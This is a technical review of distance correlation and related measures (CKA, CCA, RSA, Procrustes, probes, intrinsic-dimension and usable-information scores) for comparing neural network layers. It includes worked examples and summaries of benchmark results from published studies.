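In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers used HSIC to measure dependence across generated tokens instead of across layers. For mathematics problems, they compared the hidden state at each generated token with the hidden state the model produces when it reads the correct answer.

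The score stayed fairly flat except for sharp peaks at 0.5 to 5 per cent of the tokens, depending on the model. Many of the peaks fell on words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". The corresponding base models, without the reasoning training, had weaker peaks and lower average scores. Preventing the reasoning models from generating these words reduced their accuracy substantially, while suppressing the same number of random tokens had little effect.

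The suppression experiment shows that the words matter, but not that their hidden states hold more information about the answer than usual. HSIC measures dependence over many paired examples, but a single problem supplies only one hidden state per token and one for the answer. If the coordinates of those two vectors serve as the examples, the score measures whether the vectors have similar patterns of activation. The average scores range from 0.06 for a model based on Llama 70B to 4.04 for one based on Qwen 32B, so they can't be compared across models.

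Qian and colleagues prove that more mutual information between the sequence of states and the answer tightens the limits on a model's error rate. Their theorems use the exact total over all the states, counting only the information each state adds to the earlier ones, so a peak in HSIC at one token isn't evidence that this total has increased.

### Distance correlation in *Layer by Layer*

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) reports distance correlations for language models, but between two scores for each layer. One score describes the quality of the layer's representation, for example its entropy or its stability when typing errors are added to the text. The other measures how well the layer's activations perform as text embeddings on 32 tasks, including classification and clustering. A high distance correlation means that the quality score is closely related to performance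 on these tasks. It does not directly measure the dependence between a layer's activations and the model's output.

In Pythia-410M, a left-to-right model, all the quality scores were strongly related to task performance. DiME, which uses matrix-based entropy to test whether two altered versions of the same text match better than random pairs, had the strongest relationship. In BERT, the scores most strongly related to performance were LiDAR, which also measures stability under alterations, and the entropy of the embeddings across a data set.

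These relationships are weaker evidence if each layer supplies one data point, because Pythia-410M has only 24 blocks. Uncorrected R averages about 0.35 for two unrelated lists of 25 normally distributed numbers. Neighbouring layers also resemble each other, so any two quantities that change smoothly with depth tend to have an R well above that. R is unsigned, so a high value can mean either a positive or a negative relationship. In the rank correlations in the study's appendix, most of Pythia's quality scores were lower where performance was higher.

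In nearly every task, some intermediate layer gave better embeddings than the last one, by an average of 2 to 16 per cent depending on the model. This result doesn't depend on distance correlation, and it held for both transformers and Mamba, which processes text without attention. Among image models, Skean and colleagues found that accuracy peaked in the middle only in AIM, which learns to predict the next patch of an image. In four other vision transformers, accuracy kept rising to the last layer. As in Voita and colleagues' experiments, the training objective seems to strongly influence where in the network a useful representation appears.

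## Distance correlation beside CCA, CKA and other similarity measures

Distance correlation is closely related to CKA (centred kernel alignment), one of the most widely used measures of similarity between layers. Replacing the distances in the formula for R² with squared distances gives exactly linear CKA. Other common measures are less closely related, and two layers that look alike under one of them can look unrelated under another.

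### What the other measures calculate

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) forms a weighted sum of the neurons in each of two layers, choosing the weights so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across inputs. It then forms further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The usual score is the average of the pairs' correlations, called canonical correlations. SVCCA discards the principal components with the least variance before applying CCA. PWCCA gives more weight to a correlation if its weighted sum accounts for more of the first layer's activations, so swapping the two layers can change the score.

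Orthogonal Procrustes and linear CKA both start from matrices X and Y that hold one row per input, with each neuron's mean subtracted. Procrustes scales both matrices to an overall size of 1, rotates or reflects one to fit the other, and reports the distance that remains:

$$\min_Q\lVert XQ-Y\rVert=\sqrt{2-2\sum_i\sigma_i}.$$

The σs are the singular values of $X^\top Y$, which holds the covariance (up to a constant) between every neuron in one layer and every neuron in the other. Linear CKA adds up their squares instead:

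$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert}.$$

Double bars around a matrix mean the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. To compare two layers, it builds a table for each layer of the similarities between every pair of inputs, then correlates the entries of the two tables. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) uses Pearson's coefficient between two inputs' activations for the tables and a rank correlation to compare them. RSA can also start from Euclidean distances, as distance correlation does.

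| Measure | Changes to a layer that leave the score the same |
|---|---|
| CCA | Shifts and any invertible linear recoding |
| SVCCA, Procrustes, linear CKA, distance correlation | Shifts, rotations, reflections and one change of scale for the whole layer |
| RSA, as in *ReSi* | Reordering the neurons, or, for any single input, adding a constant to all its activations or multiplying them all by a positive number |

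The four measures in the middle row ignore the same transformations but differ in how much weight they give a layer's strongest directions.

### From squared distances to CKA

The squared distance between inputs k and l is

$$\lVert x_k-x_l\rVert^2=\lVert x_k\rVert^2+\lVert x_l\rVert^2-2\,x_k\cdot x_l.$$

The first term is the same all along a row of the table and the second all along a column, so double centring removes both. What remains is

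$$-2\,(x_k-\bar x)\cdot(x_l-\bar x),$$

or −2 times the inner product of the centred vectors. The factor of −2 appears in both layers' tables and cancels in the ratio, which leaves linear CKA. When each side is a single number, linear CKA is the square of Pearson's coefficient, as Székely and colleagues' result for squared distances implies.

Plain distances also lead to a form of CKA, with a different measure of similarity between inputs. Define

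$$k(x,x')=\tfrac12\big(\lVert x\rVert+\lVert x'\rVert-\lVert x-x'\rVert\big).$$

Double centring again removes the first two terms and leaves −½ times the table A from the distance-correlation formula, so R² equals CKA with this kernel. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of Distance-Based and RKHS-Based Statistics in Hypothesis Testing*, proved the correspondence for a broad class of distances and kernels. Software that computes CKA from precomputed similarity tables will therefore return R² if given the negated distances.

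The three-point example, x = (−1, 0, 1) and y = x², shows the effect of changing the kernel. The linear kernel multiplies two numbers, so the inputs x = −1 and x = 1 have a similarity of −1 in x but 1 in y, where they are identical. This disagreement exactly cancels the agreement of each input with itself, so linear CKA is 0. With the distance kernel, the similarity of two numbers is the smaller of their absolute values if they have the same sign, and 0 otherwise. The same two inputs now have a similarity of 0 in x, so nothing cancels the agreement and R² is about 0.316. CCA and Procrustes also detect no relationship here, because both depend only on covariances.

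RSA ignores the diagonal of the distance matrices, so only three distances remain on each side: 1, 2 and 1 for x, and 1, 0 and 1 for y. Their correlation is −1. If the data contain many copies of each point, the Pearson correlation becomes about 0.13, because pairs of copies are at distance 0 on both sides. R² is 0.316 with or without the copies. RSA subtracts only the overall mean of the distances, whereas the double centring in distance correlation also subtracts each input's average distance.

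### How much the strongest directions count

The table adds the other measures to the earlier four-point example, in which a layer outputs (u, cv) and the label is u. None of these figures comes from a published study. Each Procrustes figure is the sum of singular values, which is 1 for a perfect fit. The RSA figures use Euclidean distances, a rank correlation and many inputs at each of the four points.

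| Measure | c = 0.1 | c = 1 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RSA | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.995 | 0.71 | 0.100 |
| Distance correlation (R²) | 0.997 | 0.68 | 0.055 |
| Linear CKA | 1.000 | 0.71 | 0.010 |

As c grows, linear CKA falls in proportion to 1/c², while R² and Procrustes fall only as 1/c. Linear CKA therefore loses a signal fastest when other activity outweighs it. RSA levels off at 0.45 because ranks don't reflect how much larger one distance is than another. Only CCA stays at 1, consistent with the mutual information, which is 1 bit throughout.

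The same arithmetic explains a well-known criticism of CKA. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*, found that CKA barely changed when they removed all but about ten of a layer's principal components. Suppose that a layer has 768 components whose variances fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The first ten hold about 41 per cent of the variance. The linear CKA between the full layer and those ten components is

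$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le10}1/i^2}{\sum_{i\le768}1/i^2}}\approx0.97,$$

although 59 per cent of the variance has gone. The Procrustes sum is the square root of the share of variance that remains, about 0.64. CCA goes to the other extreme. Ten of the canonical correlations are 1 and the other 758 are 0, so their average over the full width is 0.013.

Distance correlation probably shares some of CKA's insensitivity here, because R² equals linear CKA in the limit of wide layers. Zhu and colleagues' theorem for that limit reduces the squared distance covariance to a sum of squared covariances between neurons, which is also the numerator of linear CKA.

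If the lost components were noise, 0.97 is a better answer than 0.013, but if the network used them to tell classes apart, 0.97 is badly misleading. Ding and colleagues settled the question case by case by checking whether a similarity score tracked differences in how well classifiers performed on the altered layers. Procrustes did well overall in their tests.

### Why CCA fails on wide layers

CCA gives a score of 1 in the table, but it can also give a score of 1 to unrelated layers. After centring, any list of n activations has only n − 1 free values. If a layer has at least n − 1 neurons that vary independently, a weighted sum of their activations can reproduce any centred list of n numbers. Two such layers can therefore reproduce each other's centred activations perfectly, so every canonical correlation is 1.

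*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA to the study of neural networks. It also argued that measures that ignore all invertible linear recodings cannot usefully compare layers with at least as many neurons as inputs being compared. The argument applies to the version of distance correlation that Székely and colleagues designed to ignore these recodings, because removing all linear correlation between neurons in such a layer puts every input at the same distance from every other.

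The problem starts well before that point. For two unrelated layers, the average squared canonical correlation is about p/(n − 1), where p is the width of the wider layer and n is the number of inputs. With 512 neurons and 1,000 inputs, that is 0.51. *ReSi* includes the SST2 validation set, which contains 872 sentences from film reviews. The last layer of BERT has 768 units, so CCA would give unrelated layers an average of 0.88 on these sentences, and real similarity could raise the score only a little.

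Like CCA scores, uncorrected CKA and distance correlation scores rise with layer width, but the U-centred versions remove this bias. SVCCA partly avoids the problem in CCA by reducing the number of directions before comparing them, but its score then depends on how many it keeps.

### Six tests of 24 measures

No one knows the true similarity of two trained networks, so a test of similarity measures needs a substitute. Klabunde and colleagues built six. Two use the networks' predictions. They train ten networks that differ only in their random seed, and check whether pairs with less similar last layers also differ more in accuracy or in individual outputs. (The output difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted class probabilities.)

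Three other tests use groups of five networks, with each group trained under different conditions, and check whether networks in the same group get higher similarity scores than networks in different groups. One test varies the share of random labels in the training data. Another adds a shortcut that gives away the label, such as a coloured dot in an image. The third varies the amount of augmentation, such as noise added to images. The last of the six tests checks whether similarity between two layers of a single network falls as the number of layers between them increases.

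The benchmark includes 14 architectures and seven data sets of graphs, text and images. The table shows results for BERT on SST2 and ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes. Scores for the accuracy, output and layer tests are rank correlations. The score for the group tests is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.3 for a random ordering of three groups of five. "Neighbour overlap" is the Jaccard similarity between each input's ten nearest neighbours in the two layers.

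| Test | Network | Distance correlation | Linear CKA | RSA | Procrustes | PWCCA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | BERT | −0.10 | −0.06 | −0.23 | −0.14 | −0.33 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy difference | ResNet-18 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.02 | −0.11 |
| Output difference | BERT | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.40 | −0.32 | 0.54 |
| Output difference | ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
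| Random labels | BERT | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Random labels | ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | BERT | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Shortcuts | ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | BERT | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Augmentation | ResNet-18 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
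| Layer order | BERT | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Layer order | ResNet-18 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

No measure performs best in every domain. Linear CKA ranks first overall on language, but eighth on vision and eleventh on graphs. Klabunde and colleagues suggest CKA or distance correlation for language models, neighbour overlap for vision models, and neighbourhood-based measures in general for graphs. PWCCA does no better than chance at separating the BERT groups, as expected with so few sentences per unit.

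Distance correlation and linear CKA usually score almost the same. Distance correlation is slightly but consistently better at matching output differences between language models. With one token's activations for each text, it scored higher in all six combinations of model and data set, by 0.03 to 0.14. In the same test on CIFAR-100 images, the two measures never differed by more than 0.05. Both measures' scores ranged from about 0.15 for one architecture to 0.89 for another, so the choice of network affected the score far more than the choice of measure.

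Distance correlation and linear CKA sometimes give different results. For a graph convolutional network on a data set of Flickr images, the correlation with output differences was 0.46 for distance correlation and 0.03 for linear CKA. A few inputs with very large activations could cause such a gap, because linear CKA uses squared distances, which give those inputs more influence. The benchmark doesn't test that explanation.

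All these scores depend only on how a measure ranks pairs of networks or layers, so reporting R instead of R² would not change them, and a measure can score highly even if its values are hard to interpret. The prediction tests also overstate statistical significance, because the 45 pairs come from only ten networks and are not independent. Each network appears in nine pairs.

### What the benchmark counts as similar

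Whether a similarity measure should pass the random-label test depends on how similarity is defined. In the graph experiments, each seed produced its own set of random labels, so two networks trained entirely on random labels memorised different things. The test still requires them to resemble each other more than either resembles a network trained on true labels, so a measure could fail the test and still be correct.

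RSMDiff did best on this test for a GraphSAGE network on the Flickr data, scoring 0.92 against 0.66 for linear CKA and 0.43 for distance correlation. It also scored higher than distance correlation on BERT, by 0.91 to 0.59. RSMDiff starts from the same Euclidean distance tables as distance correlation but measures how far apart they are without centring or scaling them. It therefore depends on the overall spread of the activations, which distance correlation discards. Training on random labels evidently changed this spread, so a measure that kept it could distinguish the groups.

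But keeping the spread doesn't always help. In the shortcut test on ResNet-18, RSMDiff scored 0.57, while distance correlation scored 1.00. Procrustes shows the same trade-off. Removing its scaling step raised its random-label score on BERT from 0.49 to 0.86 but lowered its correlation with output differences for GraphSAGE from 0.63 to −0.18.

Of the six tests, the layer test is the closest to the idea of information. For layers in the order i, j, k, l, it requires the outer pair, i and l, to be no more similar than the inner pair, j and k. The data-processing inequality guarantees this for mutual information in any network where each layer depends only on the one before. Distance correlation met the requirement in 96 to 99 per cent of cases for the language models, again using one token per text, but in only 63 per cent for a graph attention network on Flickr. These violations don't prove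 that distance correlation diverges from mutual information, because mutual information needn't meet the requirement for a single token or graph node.

Apart from the layer test, the benchmark uses only last layers. Its results are therefore clearly linked to predictions but provide little direct evidence about comparisons between middle layers, such as the off-diagonal cells of a heat map.

### Strong dependence with a low score

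Basile, Acevedo and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation*, present cases where distance correlation is close to 0 although the two sides depend heavily on each other. Their alternative counts how many coordinates the data really need. Points on a curve in a plane have two coordinates but an intrinsic dimension of 1, because position along the curve is enough to locate them. If X and Y are related, a data set that joins them needs fewer coordinates than the two need separately. The score is

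$$I_d\mathrm{Cor}=\frac{d(X)+d(Y)-d(X,Y)}{\max\{d(X),d(Y)\}},$$

where d is the intrinsic dimension. This copies the formula for mutual information in terms of entropies, with dimension in place of entropy.

They estimate d from each point's two nearest neighbours. If the second neighbour is μ times as far away as the first, then in d dimensions the density of μ is approximately

$$f(\mu)=d\,\mu^{-d-1}.$$

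The more dimensions the data have, the closer μ tends to be to 1, so the observed ratios reveal d.

The first test used 5,000 points on a spiral. Each coordinate alone has dimension 1, and so does the spiral, so the ideal dimension-based score is 1. The measured score was 0.98, while distance correlation was 0.02. In another test, where four variables were trigonometric functions of four others, the dimension-based score was 0.67 and distance correlation was 0.01.

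Distance correlation fails to measure the strength of the dependence in these cases, but it probably still detects it, so Basile and colleagues' conclusion that it fails is probably too broad. They report 0.00 with a spread of 0.00 for unrelated data. An uncorrected R would average about 0.025 for 5,000 unrelated pairs, so their scores must be on the scale of R², where 0.02 corresponds to an R of about 0.14. They used Zhen and colleagues' code, whose published scores look like corrected estimates. If their own scores are corrected too, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.0003, and a permutation test would almost certainly reject independence for both the spiral and the four-variable data.

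The values are low because the relationship reverses direction so often. In the four-variable test, the inputs came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of π, so the sines and cosines ran through several full cycles, and two inputs that were far apart could easily have nearly equal outputs. When Basile and colleagues instead drew the inputs uniformly from −π to π, most of the functions went through fewer cycles. Distance correlation rose from 0.01 to 0.21 and the dimension-based score from 0.67 to 0.92, even though the second set of variables was an exact function of the first in both versions.

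A test on a neural network addresses the question of information more directly. The test passed handwritten digits through 15 random layers of 784 units each. After every layer, an activation function left positive values unchanged and multiplied negative ones by a slope between 0 and 1. A slope of 1 makes the network linear, and a slope of 0 gives ReLU. As the slope decreased, distance correlation, SVCCA and both linear and Gaussian-kernel CKA between the input and the last layer all fell, and with ReLU they were below 0.5. The dimension-based score stayed above 0.75.

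For any slope above 0, every step in this network is invertible, since a square matrix of random weights almost always has an inverse. The last layer therefore determines the image exactly. No information is lost, so the fall in distance correlation across those slopes comes entirely from a change in geometry. This result is the clearest experimental counterpart of the stretched-coordinate example, and it involves no training.

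### The price of ignoring geometry

The dimension-based score can also be inaccurate. In the four-variable test, the score should have been 1, but the method estimated a joint dimension of 4.88 instead of 4 and gave a score of 0.67. With a different estimator of dimension, the score was 0.38. The score can also be too high. Basile and colleagues took image features from nine networks and compared each set with a randomly shuffled copy of itself. The scores should have been 0, but they ranged from −0.10 to 0.39 and averaged 0.17. The permutation tests correctly found no significant relationship, so the p-value is needed to interpret the score.

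As Basile and colleagues acknowledge, a score that barely changes under almost any smooth recoding is also weak evidence of whether two layers arrange their inputs alike. On 30,000 ImageNet images, the score averaged 0.87 between pairs of different networks, compared with 0.50 for distance correlation and 0.43 for linear CKA. A measure that gives nearly every pair a high score can't do much to distinguish the pairs, so the higher average doesn't make it the better comparison.

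In one variation, each network's features were shuffled among images of the same class and compared with the features in their original order. Any remaining similarity must come from the class. Distance correlation ranged from 0.25 for EfficientNet to 0.62 for CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Class membership therefore seems to account for much more of the distances in some networks than in others. The score between two networks' layers would not reveal this on its own, so the within-class shuffle is a useful addition to the fully shuffled baseline.

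The two approaches differ most on images and text. Basile and colleagues compared image encoders with text encoders on news photographs and their captions. Distance correlation was high only between encoders of the same kind, and its average over all pairs fell within the 0.25 to 0.29 range they report for existing measures. The dimension-based score averaged 0.66 and was substantial for image-text pairs too. They argue that this fits earlier experiments in which one encoder's features still worked for classification after researchers mapped them onto another's.

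Those experiments mostly used a simple linear map, however, so a strongly nonlinear relationship is a less obvious explanation for the low scores. A linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others, which alone can lower R. CCA with far more inputs than units would help distinguish these explanations. SVCCA also gave low scores across the two kinds of encoder, which is some evidence for a nonlinear link. But SVCCA discards the weakest components first, and its average is low if only a few directions match.

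### Predicting similarity from the weights

All these measures require running both networks on the same inputs. In *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026) ask whether a model can predict these similarity scores from the networks' architectures and trained weights alone. Their method, PARIS, would let someone search a large collection of networks for matching layers without first recording activations from every candidate.

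PARIS represents a layer as a graph of all the computations that lead up to it, with the weights attached to the edges. A second neural network takes these graphs as input. It is trained on pairs of layers whose similarity has already been measured on a fixed set of inputs, and tested on pairs from networks that were not used in training. One version turns each layer into a vector and computes the distance between the two vectors, so a layer's vector can be reused in every comparison. Another version processes the two graphs together.

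The main difficulty is that different weights can produce the same activations. Renumbering the hidden units of an earlier layer changes the weight matrices but not what the network computes. In the graph, this only relabels the nodes, which doesn't affect the prediction. Attention layers also allow continuous changes of this kind, because their query and key weights matter only through the product of the two matrices, which PARIS uses.

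Lin and colleagues deliberately keep other differences. A network can rescale the features in one layer and undo the change in the next. This doesn't change its output, but it can change how similar the rescaled layer is to other layers.

They report that the predictions are good enough to find closely matching layers in unfamiliar networks. The predictions also helped to choose places where one network's early layers could feed into another's later ones, although PARIS wasn't trained for that task. PARIS learns to predict scores based on CKA, nearest neighbours, and the disagreement between linear predictors fitted to the two layers, including a measure called GULP. Distance correlation isn't among them, but the design would allow it, since the method needs only a score for each training pair. A predicted score would have the properties of the measure it is based on.

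## Distance correlation beside probes

A similarity score summarises how a whole layer arranges its inputs, while a probe tests whether a small model can predict one chosen property from the layer's activations. The two approaches often agree, but each can detect a property that the other largely misses.

### Training and scoring a probe

To probe a layer, a researcher runs labelled inputs through the network, records one activation vector per input, and trains a predictor on those vectors while the network's weights stay fixed. Most probes are linear, so they multiply the activations by a weight matrix and turn the result into a prediction.

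The score comes from inputs that were not used to train the probe, because a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, when a layer has more neurons than there are training examples. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) trained each probe on 400 samples per class, chose the best version on 50 per class from a different town, and tested it on 50 per class from yet another. It also standardised every neuron, because the spread of activations differed substantially between layers.

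The score shows whether this kind of model can read this property from this layer. A good score proves that the information is present and gives a minimum amount in bits. If the probe assigns probability p(y|t) to the correct label y after reading activations t, then

$$I(T;Y)\ \ge\ H(Y)-E\big[-\log_2 p(y|t)\big].$$

Distance correlation (R) has no such conversion into bits. A poor probe score proves much less than a good one. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages, so a poor score from a linear probe doesn't show that the structure is absent.

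### When the probe learns the task itself

A flexible probe can score well by learning the task itself, even if the layer represents the property no better than the raw input does. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers. Their probes labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech. The control task gave each distinct word a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

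A linear probe on the first layer scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

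Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes use word identity as a shortcut to the part of speech, and that word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because they would tag "love" always as a noun or always as a verb, so the best model for the task is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.5 per cent on the random tags, although other tests had suggested it was the most selective. A layer that identifies the word also determines its random tag, so random tags don't guarantee that the layer lacks the answer.

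A control works best when it tests for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

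### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In their online code, the sender transmits a small first portion of the labels without using the activations. Both sides train the same probe on that portion and use its predictions to compress the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far. With K classes and portions ending at $t_1,t_2,\dots,t_S$, the total length is

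$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\,|\,x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big).$$

A probe that needs many examples makes poor predictions early on, which increases the total number of bits. The table gives their results for ELMo with a probe that has two hidden layers. Layer 0 holds the word vectors before any recurrent layer.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags (kilobits) | Code length, random tags (kilobits) |
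|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet the real tags take 43 per cent fewer bits to encode. Description length therefore reveals a regularity that accuracy does not. But it doesn't settle the argument over layers 1 and 2, because the real tags take the fewest bits at layer 1, while the gap between real and random tags is larger at layer 2. The code length for real tags measures how easily the probe learns parts of speech from a layer, but not how much of that ease comes from recognising words.

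### A current study of 58 word properties

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, probed every layer of ten language models for 58 properties of words, such as frequency, concreteness and emotional tone. Most of the target values came from human ratings or reaction times. The probes were ridge regressions, which are linear and penalise large weights. Each one used 4,000 words, with five-fold cross-validation and ten repetitions. The score was the share of variance explained in held-out words. (This is also written R² but has nothing to do with distance correlation.)

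Frequency was most accessible in early layers, and properties such as concreteness and emotional tone were most accessible in later ones. This order was broadly similar across models. Placing words in sentences, rather than feeding them in alone, raised the median selectivity by 0.112 and changed how selectivity varied across layers. This choice would also affect distance correlation, because it changes the vectors.

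The final layer did not have the highest selectivity for any property in any model. But selectivity here is the probe's score on the real ratings minus its score on shuffled ratings, which ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. A negative score means that the probe did worse than always guessing the average, so subtracting it raises selectivity most in the layers where the probe overfits noise most.

The effect shows up in the five encoders, models like BERT that read text in both directions. The last fifth of their layers contained 7 per cent of the best layers by selectivity but 30 per cent by unadjusted score. An even spread would give 20 per cent, so whether late encoder layers have more or less than their share of the best layers depends on the adjustment. In the five decoders, which generate text from left to right, the share was below 1 per cent by either measure, so the evidence that late layers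 are rarely the best is much stronger.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the choice of probe into the definition of information. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of predictors that an observer may use, for example all linear classifiers. The usable information that a layer T holds about Y is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(T\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y|T),\qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y|T)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}E\big[-\log_2 f_T(Y)\big].$$

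The first term is the lowest average loss that any permitted predictor can reach without reading the activations, and the second is the lowest it can reach after reading them. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear predictors with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, the result is proportional to the variance that a linear regression explains. When $\mathcal V$ is suitably limited, Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the estimation error that typically shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples.

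Unlike mutual information, usable information can rise from one layer to the next. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the processing creates no new information but makes existing information easier to use. This fits Alain and Bengio's finding, recounted in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), that linear classifiers separate the classes better at later layers of deep convolutional networks.

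The rise depends on using the same kind of probe at every layer. Cheong instead lets $\mathcal V$ at each layer be the rest of the network, with every possible setting of its weights, so the set of probes shrinks as fewer layers remain. Usable information about the label then can't increase with depth, because any prediction a decoder can make from layer 5's output can also be made from layer 4's output by applying layer 5 and then that decoder.

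### Two layers on which the methods disagree

In the stretched-coordinate example with c = 10, a linear probe recovers the label u from the layer (u, 10v) without error, although R is only 0.23.

The opposite can happen when the label depends on a combination of signals. In a hypothetical example, a layer's two neurons output independent signs, u and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the label is their product, uv. Together the neurons determine the label, so the layer holds 1 bit of information about it.

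A least-squares linear probe explains nothing. The covariance between the label and u is the average of u × uv, which equals the average of v, or 0. The covariance with v is 0 for the same reason. The best weights are therefore both 0, and the probe always predicts the mean. Logistic regression also ends up with zero weights, so the usable information for that kind of probe is 0 bits. (A straight line can put three of the four points on the correct side, so a classifier trained directly for accuracy could reach 75 per cent.)

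For R, take any point and list its distances to itself, to the point where only v differs, to the point where only u differs, and to the point where both differ:

$$\text{layer: }0,\;2,\;2,\;2\sqrt2\qquad\qquad\text{label: }0,\;2,\;2,\;0.$$

As in the stretched example, double centring just subtracts the means, here 1.707 and 1:

$$A:\;-1.707,\;0.293,\;0.293,\;1.121\qquad\qquad B:\;-1,\;1,\;1,\;-1.$$

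The squared distance covariance is (1.707 + 0.293 + 0.293 − 1.121)/4 = 0.293. The squared distance variances are 1.086 for the layer and 1 for the label, which gives

$$R^2=\frac{0.293}{\sqrt{1.086\times1}}\approx0.281,\qquad R\approx0.53.$$

A probe with a small hidden layer would predict the label perfectly. If the network's next layer computed uv in a single neuron, the information a linear probe recovers would rise from 0 bits to 1 bit, while the mutual information would stay at 1 bit.

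R's advantage here is easily lost. Adding eight more independent signs to the layer lowers its R with the product uv to about 0.14. Zhu and colleagues found this weakness for nonlinear dependence in wide layers. A nonlinear probe could still learn the rule, given enough examples to find the two relevant neurons.

### Both methods on the same layers

Speech models provide the most direct comparison of a similarity measure with trained predictors. In *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) studied wav2vec 2.0, which learns from unlabelled recordings by identifying masked stretches of speech. They chose measures that need no trained classifier: PWCCA (the weighted form of CCA), mutual information estimated from clusters, and tests such as deciding from cosine similarity whether two recordings contain the same word. Acoustic features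 were strongest in the shallowest layers, followed by speech sounds, word identity and word meaning in progressively deeper layers. The deepest layers partly reversed this trend.

In *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*, Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) checked whether such scores predict how useful a layer is. They measured PWCCA between each layer and word labels, then trained separate models on single frozen layers for tasks such as speech recognition and identifying a speaker's intent. Across ten combinations of task and model, the average rank correlation between PWCCA scores and task performance was 0.90. For every task that depended on meaning, the best layer was among the top three by PWCCA.

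Two late layers of the large wav2vec 2.0 model had high scores of 0.6 against speech-sound labels, but the speech recognisers trained on them failed to converge. The 0.90 is also less precise than it looks, because each correlation is calculated from about a dozen layers, and neighbouring layers resemble each other.

This is good evidence for CCA, but it applies only partly to distance correlation. CCA learns weighted sums of neurons, which Pasad and colleagues fitted on 80% of the data and scored on a held-out 10%. With word labels as the target, this is close to training a linear probe. CCA also compensates for stretched coordinates, which distance correlation doesn't do.

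Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, explain the link between similarity and decoding mathematically. Give each input a target value, collect the values in a list z, and fit a linear readout to each of two layers X and Y. The readout from X maximises

$$\frac1n z^\top Xw-\frac12 w^\top G(X)\,w,$$

where G sets the cost of the weights w. Now average the agreement between the two layers' predictions over random targets whose values are independent across inputs. If the cost depends only on the size of the weights, the normalised average is exactly linear CKA. If it depends only on the size of the predictions, and the layers are equally wide, the result is the average squared canonical correlation from CCA.

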